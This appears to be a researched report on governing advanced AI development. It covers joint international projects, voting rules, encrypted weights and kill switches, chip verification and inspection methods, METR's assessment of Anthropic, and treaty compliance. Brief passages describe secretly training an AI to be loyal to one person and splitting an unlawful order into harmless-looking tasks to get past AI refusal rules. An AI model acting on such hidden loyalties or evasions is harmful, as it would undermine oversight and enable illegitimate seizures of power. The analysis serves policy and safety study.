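Medical progress could also change the answer. In Bostrom's example, a treatment developed without superintelligence soon slows age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait 50 years with about the same risk of dying that they now face in less than ten. But waiting would become more dangerous if existing AI helped people make biological weapons that only more advanced AI could defend against.

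Safety tests may give only a rough estimate of the remaining risk. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. If the tests were independent, the safer system would have about a 35% chance of passing ten in a row, and the more dangerous one about 11%. Ten straight passes would be encouraging, but they could easily come from the more dangerous system.

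## Would one shared international project be safer than several rivals?

A slowdown gains little if developers spend it preparing to race again. If they built advanced AI together, they would have nobody to race, but everyone's safety would depend on how that one project made decisions. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international ownership, and several researchers have proposed joint projects for AI.

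### The case for collaboration

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals". Rivals could accept this principle long before they were ready to merge their projects.

According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's argument, rivals who collaborate could take more care, advance more slowly, share safety ideas, avoid a damaging conflict over who wins, and divide the benefits more fairly. Bostrom thinks they can agree more easily early on, when nobody knows who would gain most from a deal, but few governments think the subject is worth negotiating about at that stage. By late 2026 governments took it more seriously, but the leaders also knew how much they would be giving up.

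One participant in the group predicted that everyone would support the common good principle until somebody gained an advantage. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted that a secretive international project would make sense if building superintelligence took long, gradual work. He also thought companies might invest in safety for selfish reasons, for example because customers rewarded it.

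### A closed consortium

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single organisation with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Nobody else could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Member countries would make cloud companies block larger runs and would restrict chip exports to non-members.

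MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable. If it failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first results to be scientific, such as medical discoveries, which it could share with every member at little cost.

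The laboratory would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and its most sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks. Each scientist would know only part of the work and could go to prison for revealing it. All countries could join the ban and share the benefits, but only selected researchers would see the most advanced systems.

According to *Taking control* (2023), innovation would go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe and beneficial. They might well disagree about whether a proof of safety covered the right dangers. The design depends on how they would settle such disagreements, but the proposal doesn't include a voting rule.

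### A project owned by countries

Forethought, a research group, prefers a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built such a network alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Instead, it founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested money, earned a return, and had votes in proportion to their use of the system. By 1969 the network covered the whole world, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

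Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI. It is an unusually specific but unfinished research note, which its author doesn't currently plan to take further. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be. This would speed up AI at first, with the aim of getting the project far enough ahead to slow down at the most dangerous stages.

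Members would need the project's permission for any other training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. If companies could build frontier models with less compute than that, the project wouldn't actually have a monopoly. Non-member countries that respected the limit would receive cheap access to AI, some of the profits, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI trade with non-members that didn't respect the limit.

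China could invest but wouldn't be a founder, because Forethought assumes that the United States wouldn't accept it as one. The Chinese government might see this more as a larger American project than a shared one.

### Companies that anyone can invest in

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AI development to companies but letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. A rival country such as China could own perhaps 20% of a company. The company's home government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the company. Bostrom thinks property law is better tested than any new institution, and that this model could start immediately because many companies in the industry already sell shares to the public.

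He also argues that it would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. Both are extremely unequal, with a coefficient of about 0.96 for the American project and, by his estimate, 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

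Owning shares also doesn't guarantee influence. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some 1,000. If 99.9% of a company's shares carried one vote and the other 0.1% carried 1,000, the owners of that 0.1% would have just over half the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and would like votes to be widely distributed too.

The three designs compare as follows:

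| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | Member countries support it jointly | Countries and private investors | Anyone who buys shares |
| **Votes** | No rule yet | Countries vote in proportion to their stake | Shareholders vote, some with many votes per share |
| **Access** | Members share results that pass safety checks | Members and cooperative non-members can buy access | Companies sell products within government limits |
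| **Security** | One isolated site, or a few linked laboratories | Founders each hold part of the model | The company protects its models under government rules |
| **Exclusivity** | No other advanced AI project | Large outside training runs need permission | One company or several |

People also propose a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. Some versions would include only Western allies and others the whole world, while a 2024 report from the International Center for Future Generations describes the idea in its title as "The EU's Seat at the Table". Bostrom points out that a laboratory with staff from around the world would struggle to keep out spies, which is a much smaller problem in basic physics. Such a laboratory also wouldn't stop anyone else from building AI unless countries agreed to a separate ban.

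### Who could block a decision

Suppose the members of Forethought's project are deciding whether to release a new model. The United States has 52% of the votes and the other eight founders have 15% between them. Assume those eight have equal shares and other countries hold and vote the remaining 33%. (In practice, companies could own some of that 33%, but they couldn't vote.) A release needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

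| Who votes against | Votes in favour | Founders in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 48% | 8 | Blocked |
| Any four other founders | 92.5% | 5 | Blocked |
| All the non-founders | 67% | 9 | Passes |
| All the non-founders and one founder other than the United States | 65.1% | 8 | Blocked |

Four allies with only 7.5% of the votes could therefore stop a release. China couldn't do so alone, even if it bought the entire 23% that the project would offer to non-founders.

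But the draft treaty attached to Forethought's proposal leaves out the requirement that six founders agree. Without it, the United States and any countries with another 14.7% of the votes could release a model even if all eight allies objected. The omission may be an oversight, but it would remove most of the allies' power.

Most other decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. These seem to include starting a training run, as long as the project followed a safety policy that two-thirds of the votes had approved. If "deployment" means only release to customers, the United States would also need no ally's consent to use a new model inside the project to speed up AI research.

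In the original Intelsat, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. For budgets, contracts and launches, the 12.5% requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but couldn't block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

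The United States got these favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them, and from 1973 the members capped its share at 40%. Forethought's project would also start with temporary terms, which members would replace within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. That could be too late, because if AGI quickly led to superintelligence, a country that controlled it might no longer need its allies' agreement.

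### Giving rivals a share

Rivals can also stay separate but agree to share the benefits, which makes losing less painful. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the safety that a leader can afford is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Suppose that neither of two teams would get anything from the other's success, so enmity is 1. They then sign a binding contract that gives the loser a third of the winner's gains. The winner keeps two-thirds, so losing is now half as good as winning and enmity falls to 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

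| Loser's share | Enmity | Risk of disaster | Leader's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 80% | 0.20 |
| One third | 0.5 | 60% | 0.27 |
| Four ninths | 0.2 | 0% | 0.56 |

The leader does better by promising away almost half the prize, because it no longer has to take such big risks to stay ahead.

But real rivals want more than money. A government that fears domination won't feel much safer for owning shares in the company that might make it possible. Bostrom accepts that shares wouldn't persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects today. He thinks shares might make those projects smaller or less urgent, and could persuade rivals to give them up if everyone could see that racing was extremely dangerous.

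On the other hand, even a small share of an enormous fortune might be enough for most people. As Bostrom says, someone who owned ten solar systems could satisfy most personal wants about as well as someone who owned 1,000 galaxies. But a small share wouldn't satisfy people who mainly want more than their rivals.

### Can anyone trust a promise to share?

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies commit in advance to donate a large part of any extraordinary profits. The clause would apply only if a company's profits reached a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. For example, if the threshold were 1% and the world produced $100 trillion a year, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits exceeded $1 trillion. Most companies never expect to make that much, so they would expect the promise to cost them little. O'Keefe and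 colleagues argue that American corporate law allows such a promise.

Donations reduce enmity only if rivals value the causes that receive the money. A Chinese AI company would gain little from an American company's donation to global health. A contract that paid rivals directly would give them a stronger reason not to race, but would do less for everyone else.

The promise is also hard to make credible, because the company would have to keep it just when it had become extremely rich and powerful. It could spend its income on more chips instead of reporting a profit, or its government could take the money first. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the courts. The clause is therefore most useful if the winner becomes very rich but can still be forced to obey the law.

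Bostrom suggests several ways to protect foreign investors from the home government. A company could spread its data centres over many countries, so that no single government could seize them all. Rich and powerful people who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

Foreign governments could also share control of a kill switch. For example, nine countries could each send regular coded signals to the data centres, which would keep running only while they received at least four of the nine. Any six countries, but no fewer, could then shut them down by withholding their signals. However, a government with physical control of a data centre might be able to remove the switch. Foreign investors would also hesitate to shut down a company whose profits they hoped to share.

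### What competitors can prevent

Rival projects can threaten safety by racing, but they can also stop each other from seizing power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

When several companies build advanced AI, each employs experts who could recognise misconduct at another and would benefit from exposing it. The companies also compete for customers, so people outside them get access to capable models. A single project could keep its best systems to itself and would probably work more closely with the government.

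A single project would make a coup easier. Someone inside it might secretly train its AI to be loyal to one person, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to find out. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, but they might no longer need them if AI could do that work. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also raises the possibility, which it describes as speculative, that the first project to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other country.

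A single Western project would at least end the race between Western companies. But laws could restrain that race too, and competition can encourage companies to publish safety research and criticise each other's systems. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling compute might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety, or China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up. A single project would have fewer systems to guard but be a more tempting target for spies.

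An international project would be harder for one president to misuse, because other governments could object and might control some of the computers. But it could be harder for outsiders to restrain. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that other countries could threaten a national project with war or refuse to supply it with chipmaking equipment. If those countries join the project, fewer powerful outsiders remain to apply that pressure.

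In its 2026 note, Forethought still tentatively favours an international project over an American government project, a UN project or regulated private companies. Its case is strongest against a purely American government project, which would have no foreign partners to restrain it, and weaker against regulated companies, which already restrain each other. A joint project that included China could end the most dangerous race. One limited to Western allies would lose the checks Western companies provide and might still have to race China.

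### Would the safeguards hold?

Forethought's project would encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and give every founder a part. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This would protect a stored model, but a running model is harder to protect because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run it, so whoever controls the building might find a way to copy them. The United States would also host half the project's computers, and only a kill switch that still worked could stop it from using them to train a new model.

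Weighted votes protect allies only if the losing side obeys. At first the allies could enforce a vote by withholding something the United States needs, such as the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. They would lose much of that power once the United States had enough chips to build AGI.

Transparency could help people discover an attempted coup, but it conflicts with security. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 workers at its peak, to show that a large project can keep secrets. Bostrom uses the same project as a warning about democratic control. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of it, and Harry Truman, then vice president, didn't learn of it until after Roosevelt's death.

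A shared project could publish its AI's rules and safety test results while keeping the weights and training methods secret. It would need a safe way for employees to report abuse. Otherwise, a scientist at MAGIC who discovered a secretly loyal AI might have to choose between keeping quiet and risking prison.

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers and officials sometimes do. Forethought's draft treaty calls for rules, approved by two-thirds of the votes, that prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. An AI with such rules might refuse a president's order to cancel an election. But the president could divide the plan into thousands of harmless-looking tasks, get a friendly court to declare it lawful, or have someone retrain a copy of the AI without the rules.

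Outsiders would therefore have to keep checking that the AI in use was the one members had approved. A participant in the *Superintelligence 28* discussion suggested having one team write the software while outside teams studied it and looked for flaws. If the outside teams worked for different governments, they could replace some of the scrutiny competitors now provide. But they would also learn how to build such a system, which could start a new race if the project broke up.

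## Can countries check that others comply?

Whether countries build advanced AI together or agree to hold back separately, each will want proof that the others aren't doing more than they admit. Verification means checking that a party keeps an agreement instead of trusting it to do so. For AI, inspectors would have to find out where the chips are, what they are used for, and whether anyone is continuing forbidden research.

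In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could check on each other even if one of them spent billions of dollars on cheating. They think countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon. But most of the technical methods still needed years of research, so governments would have to let inspectors in instead.

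### What inspectors have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that a declared training run produced the model its developer claims, that this model has the properties the agreement requires, that known data centres aren't doing undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden a large number of chips.

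A country that wanted to cheat would do so where inspectors were least likely to notice. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation in a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding hidden chips, the country would use hidden chips, and the chance of catching it would be about 30%.

The table compares the main methods, drawing mostly on these two studies.

| Method | What it can establish | How intrusive it is | Ready in 2026? |
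|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and inspections | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Foreign inspectors and cameras in data centres, but no access to code | Yes, if governments agree |
| Chip tracking | Where new chips go after they leave the factory | Inspectors in chip factories, or chips that report roughly where they are | Registry yes, secure location reports no |
| Remote sensing | Where someone is building large data centres or power supplies | Hardly at all | Yes |
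| Monitoring hardware | What chips are doing, sometimes in full detail | From power readings to a complete view of the work | Mostly no |
| Repeating declared work | Whether an operator's log is accurate | Needs code and models | No |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that employees know about, including research | Questions for employees, with some risk of abuse | Yes, but nobody knows how well they would work |
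| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Secret and hostile | Yes |

AI verification is a young field. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates its beginning to a paper published a month before GPT-3 came out in 2020. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the methods still varied in maturity and that finding practical arrangements would take more research and testing.

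### Finding the chips

Each country would declare its data centres and the AI chips in them in a registry, and update it whenever chips moved or changed owners. Inspectors would look for a random sample of those chips. Suppose a company has declared 10,000 chips at one site and 1% of them are missing. The chance that inspectors find nothing wrong after looking for 100 chips is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 300 chips it is about 5%. They can therefore be fairly sure that nearly all the chips are present without checking every one. Between visits, cameras and guards at the exits could make sure that nobody removed any chips.

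Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that countries could set up a registry of AI chips in less than a year. Filling it in would be harder, because millions of chips already existed and, as far as they knew, no central record showed who had them. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could count the chips at these factories and track each one to its data centre.

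Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down its location. Each chip needs a secret digital key to prove that it is the one replying. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips protected their keys well enough against the most capable governments, and estimated that a reliable system would take two to four years.

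Satellites can detect the construction of big data centres without anyone's permission, but they probably can't tell whether a data centre holds AI chips or stores videos. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. For smaller sites, they prefer tracking the chips themselves, because a lost chip is hard to distinguish from other computer parts.

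### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating some of it. The operator logs every job and saves enough detail to reproduce it. Inspectors then pick random parts of the logged jobs and rerun them on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the inspectors can be more confident in the log. They then add up the logged hours to see whether the declared jobs account for all the chips' time.

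Small gaps in this accounting matter. If inspectors can explain 98% of the chip-hours at a site with 10,000 chips, the other 2% equals 200 chips working full time. Under the assumptions in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 200 H100 chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP of training, the most that treaty would allow, in about two months.

Repeating work also requires access to code and models, which Scher and Thiergart think governments may one day guard as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. The trusted computers could in principle reveal only whether the log was accurate. But the two countries would first have to build computers that neither suspected of leaking, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed this as an unsolved problem.

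A less intrusive method is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together have to share updates constantly. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one update is about 200 gigabytes. If inspectors divided a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allowed only a slow connection between groups, people could still use existing models to answer questions, because a page of text is only a few thousand bytes, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

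Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the best options if countries need verification soon, because it uses existing equipment and doesn't require access to code. However, the limits might be too strict for models that work with images or video, and they might stop working if developers changed how they train AI.

Inspectors could also measure the chips' electricity use. While an approved job was running, they would briefly review its code and record its pattern of power use. After that, they would watch only the power meter and investigate if the pattern changed. Devices that intercept data passing between chips would reveal more, though the most powerful versions would need redesigned hardware.

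Monitoring built into the chips could reveal the most, but each country would have to trust that the manufacturer hadn't given the other a secret way in. Scher and Thiergart prefer, at first, to put a small secure processor beside each existing chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could develop this in one to two years and install it within another year. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around both kinds of monitoring until there is much more research and testing.

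If an agreement limits what models can do rather than how much computing they use, inspectors have to be sure they are testing the right model. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board considers it part of verification to check that developers have done their safety tests properly. Some chips can run software in a sealed environment. Inspectors could use this to test a model without seeing its weights and to confirm that it is the one the developer uses, but they would still learn little from a poor test.

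### Asking the people who would know

Research on better algorithms may use few chips, so inspectors who watched only hardware could easily miss it. But it does need skilled people. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI or advanced chipmaking, and suggest that governments check whether any of them have joined a secret project. Inspectors could interview researchers and compare their answers. Countries could also give employees a protected, confidential way to report violations.

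The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it, for the same reason that more actors made a mistake more likely in the unilateralist's curse. If each of 50 people has an independent 2% chance of reporting a project in a given year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. With five people, the chance is only 10%. In practice these chances aren't independent, since employees who fear the same government may all keep quiet.

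Intelligence agencies already recruit informants and intercept messages without the other country's consent. But an agency that finds a violation may be unable to prove it without exposing its sources. Other members of the agreement would then have to decide whether to punish a country on the word of its rival.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is optimistic about simple methods such as having inspectors work on site, examine the hardware and question employees. With these in place, it argues, an unapproved training run would be as hard to hide as a plane taking off without the air-traffic controller noticing. That is plausible for a huge run in a data centre that inspectors already know about, but less convincing for a small group working on algorithms somewhere else.

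AI might eventually help enforce the rules on research. Since AI systems now do much of the work in AI companies, countries could agree to train them to refuse tasks that break the agreement. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that a few years of work would probably make this feasible for the systems of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Such training depends on alignment, the problem the agreement is supposed to give researchers time to solve.

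### Combining several checks

None of these methods is reliable enough alone. But if three independent checks each detect a violation half the time, all three will miss it only 12.5% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend six layers of checks: monitoring built into chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and intelligence gathering. Each layer covers all four parts of the verification job.

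Real checks share weaknesses. Two of them might rely on the same incomplete list of data centres, for instance. Suppose a shared weakness has a 20% chance of defeating all three checks. If each check still misses half of all violations overall, it must miss 37.5% of them when the shared weakness doesn't matter. The chance that all three miss a violation is then 20% + 80% × 0.375³, or about 24%, almost twice the 12.5% for independent checks.

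More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent checks has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest country in a given year, the results depend on how many alarms it takes to make an accusation:

| Alarms needed | Chance of catching a violation | Chance of accusing an honest country |
|---|---|---|
| One | 87.5% | 14% |
| Two | 50% | 0.7% |
| Three | 12.5% | 0.01% |

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a country cheats in a given year. If one alarm is enough for an accusation, only about a quarter of accusations will be correct. If two are required, more than three quarters will be correct, but half of all violations will go unnoticed. A sensible agreement would use a single alarm to justify a closer inspection and require more evidence before anyone imposed sanctions or bombed a data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that refusing an inspection could itself count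 as a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what was inside a site they couldn't enter.

### Catching a violation in time

Proof is of little use if it arrives after a cheating country has gained a dangerous capability. Verification can therefore prevent the danger only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

The response includes confirming the violation, deciding what to do, and actually stopping it.

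Under the draft treaty, a country with 100,000 H100s could break out in about 12 days if that took 10²⁶ FLOP of training. If other countries needed five days to respond, they would have to detect the violation within a week. Inspectors who visited every 30 days and never missed anything would have only a 23% chance of arriving within a week of a violation that started on a random day. The site would need weekly visits or continuous monitoring, and somebody would have to be ready to act on the findings.

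Countries can also lengthen the breakout time. Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, which would turn 12 days into more than three years. Limits on data exchange could lengthen it even further, since a single group of 128 H100s would need about 25 years to do 10²⁶ FLOP. But these measures would mainly slow a secret violation. If a country expelled the inspectors and openly rewired its data centres, its breakout time would be 12 days plus the time needed for rewiring, though other countries would know immediately that it had broken the agreement.

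### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 the American company Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit, measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The result is useful evidence of what outside inspectors can learn. METR had access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied figures on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

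Anthropic also showed METR test scores for unreleased models, but could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. So METR was studying the company's records more than testing its technology. It had less access than Amodei has promised to evaluators embedded in the company.

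Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Part of the evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

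This uncertainty would make a speed limit hard to enforce. If a law allowed companies to advance at up to 1.5 times the old rate, METR's best estimate would put Anthropic over the limit. But some of METR's alternative analyses would put the company well under it, so Anthropic could challenge the finding in good faith.

The access still revealed things outsiders couldn't have known. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the scores of unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. A country could easily underestimate a rival's pace if it judged only by the rival's public products.

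METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

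METR published this on 5 November, almost four months after the date of those models and 12 weeks after its access began. Evaluators who work permanently at a company could be faster because they would already know what data it keeps. But an inspection that took 12 weeks would be far too slow for a breakout time of 12 days.

Anthropic also invited METR in. A government that had something to hide would be less helpful than a company that wanted to show it was open. But a treaty could give inspectors a right to see certain records, and METR had no such right.

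### Secrecy

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration was likely to continue.

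Anthropic said it wanted to remove details "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, and METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's reason is serious, because evidence of why a developer is progressing so fast may show its rivals how to do the same. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and readers of the redacted version can't tell whether that is happening.

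Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the full assessment. That might satisfy the American government, but China can't subpoena an American company, and neither country would want the other's inspectors to learn its best training methods.

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. This should be easiest for narrow questions, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit, because a trusted computer can give a yes-or-no answer. It is much harder for the kind of question METR studied, where much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and the evaluators didn't all agree.

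Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring could leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Because some monitoring hardware could also shut chips down, they want several parties to approve any shutdown. This would protect a country from a single hostile inspector, but waiting for several governments to agree would slow the response.

### Better algorithms

Verification also has to keep up with research. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined several possible agreements. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to a summary by IAPS, a think tank. Pessimism about technology seems wise, because a verification system that works when an agreement begins could fail a few years later even if no one breaks a rule on chips.

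If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, a breakout that took 12 days at the start would take two days a year later with the same chips. Even if verification had made the breakout 100 times as long, it would be back to 12 days after about two and a half years.

Restricting research could slow this down, but that rule would be the hardest for inspectors to check. Once the breakout time fell to two days, an accused country could complete its breakout within the five days the draft treaty gives it to explain itself. Other countries would have to act before hearing its explanation, or agree well in advance to keep far fewer chips.

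## Would governments make and keep an agreement?

A government deciding whether to cheat on an agreement will weigh what it could gain against the chance that inspectors would catch it and what other countries would do in response.

### When compliance pays

Suppose other countries have a probability q of catching a government that cheats. If they catch it, it ends up worse off than if it had complied, by an amount L. If they don't, it gains G. Cheating doesn't pay when

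qL > (1 − q)G

For G = 10 and L = 20, this becomes 20q > 10 − 10q, so q must be more than one third. In general, q must be more than G ÷ (G + L):

| Gain from cheating (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 20 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 98% |

Harsher penalties can make up for weak inspections when a government would gain only modestly by breaking an agreement, but even very good inspections may not deter it when the gain is enormous.

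The formula also assumes that other countries can still punish a country after catching it cheating. Suppose inspectors discover 90% of violations, but only a quarter of those discoveries come before the country finishes building its system. If the finished system gives the country a decisive strategic advantage, it can ignore later sanctions, so only the early discoveries count and q is 22.5%. With G = 10 and L = 20, the expected gain from cheating is then greater than the expected loss.

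For the same reason, countries can't rely on what usually makes them keep promises, which is that they will need each other's cooperation again. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two countries that both hold back get 3 each. If they play once a year for ten years and always hold back, each gets 30. A country that cheats in the first year gets 4 that year. If its rival then races too, it gets only 2 a year afterwards, for a total of 22, which is less than it would have got by holding back. But if one year of cheating made the country dominant for good, it could get 4 every year, for a total of 40.

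Fear of the technology, by contrast, gives governments less reason to cheat, as in Conitzer's model. If a government thinks a secret project has an 80% chance of gaining it 10 and a 20% chance of losing it 100 in a disaster, the project is worth −12 on average, and the government has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. If it puts the chance of disaster at 1%, the project is worth almost 9. Convincing governments of the danger could therefore improve compliance as much as better inspections would.

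Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an agreement between the two countries should make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Under Wagman's proposal, the two governments would agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. These signs might include AI doing much more AI research by itself or a sudden jump in a developer's use of compute. If they showed danger approaching faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or stop.

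Governments that disagree about privacy, censorship and military power might still accept such a list, because none of them wants to lose control of its own AI. But each would have reason to deny that a warning sign had appeared in its own country. METR's assessment of Anthropic gave a range of plausible speeds even though METR had months of access, so a government could easily dispute a reading it disliked.

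### Self-enforcing treaties

There is no world government to make countries obey treaties. The economist Scott Barrett therefore studied treaties that are self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. His 1994 article *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* was about pollution, but the logic also applies to AI.

Suppose ten countries can each restrain AI development. A country that does so loses 5, but each of the ten, including itself, gains 2. If all ten hold back, each gets 10 × 2 − 5 = 15. A country that holds back alone gets 2 − 5 = −3, so none will do it alone.

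Three countries could sustain a treaty. Each would get 3 × 2 − 5 = 1, and if one left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop and everyone would get nothing. But a fourth member would get 4 × 2 − 5 = 3 by staying and 3 × 2 = 6 by leaving, because the other three would still have reason to continue and it would benefit from their restraint. The treaty therefore ends up with three members and seven free riders, although all ten countries would be much better off if everyone joined. Barrett similarly concluded that treaties tend to attract many members only when there is little to gain from cooperating.

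Members can change this by withholding something from outsiders, such as AI chips. If refusing to sell them chips lowers each outsider's payoff by 4, the country that left the group of four would get only 2, compared with 3 if it stayed. It therefore stays, and every other country has the same reason to join. The threat has to be believable, though, and refusing to sell chips also costs the sellers money.

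An agreement between just the United States and China would have less of a free-rider problem, because each would know that if it left, the other would stop holding back. But the threat to resume racing deters a country only if the other could still catch up. And the two couldn't ignore everyone else for long if a third country were only a couple of years behind.

### What the United States and China want

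The American government wants to stay ahead of China in AI. In September Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Collins, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, argued that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

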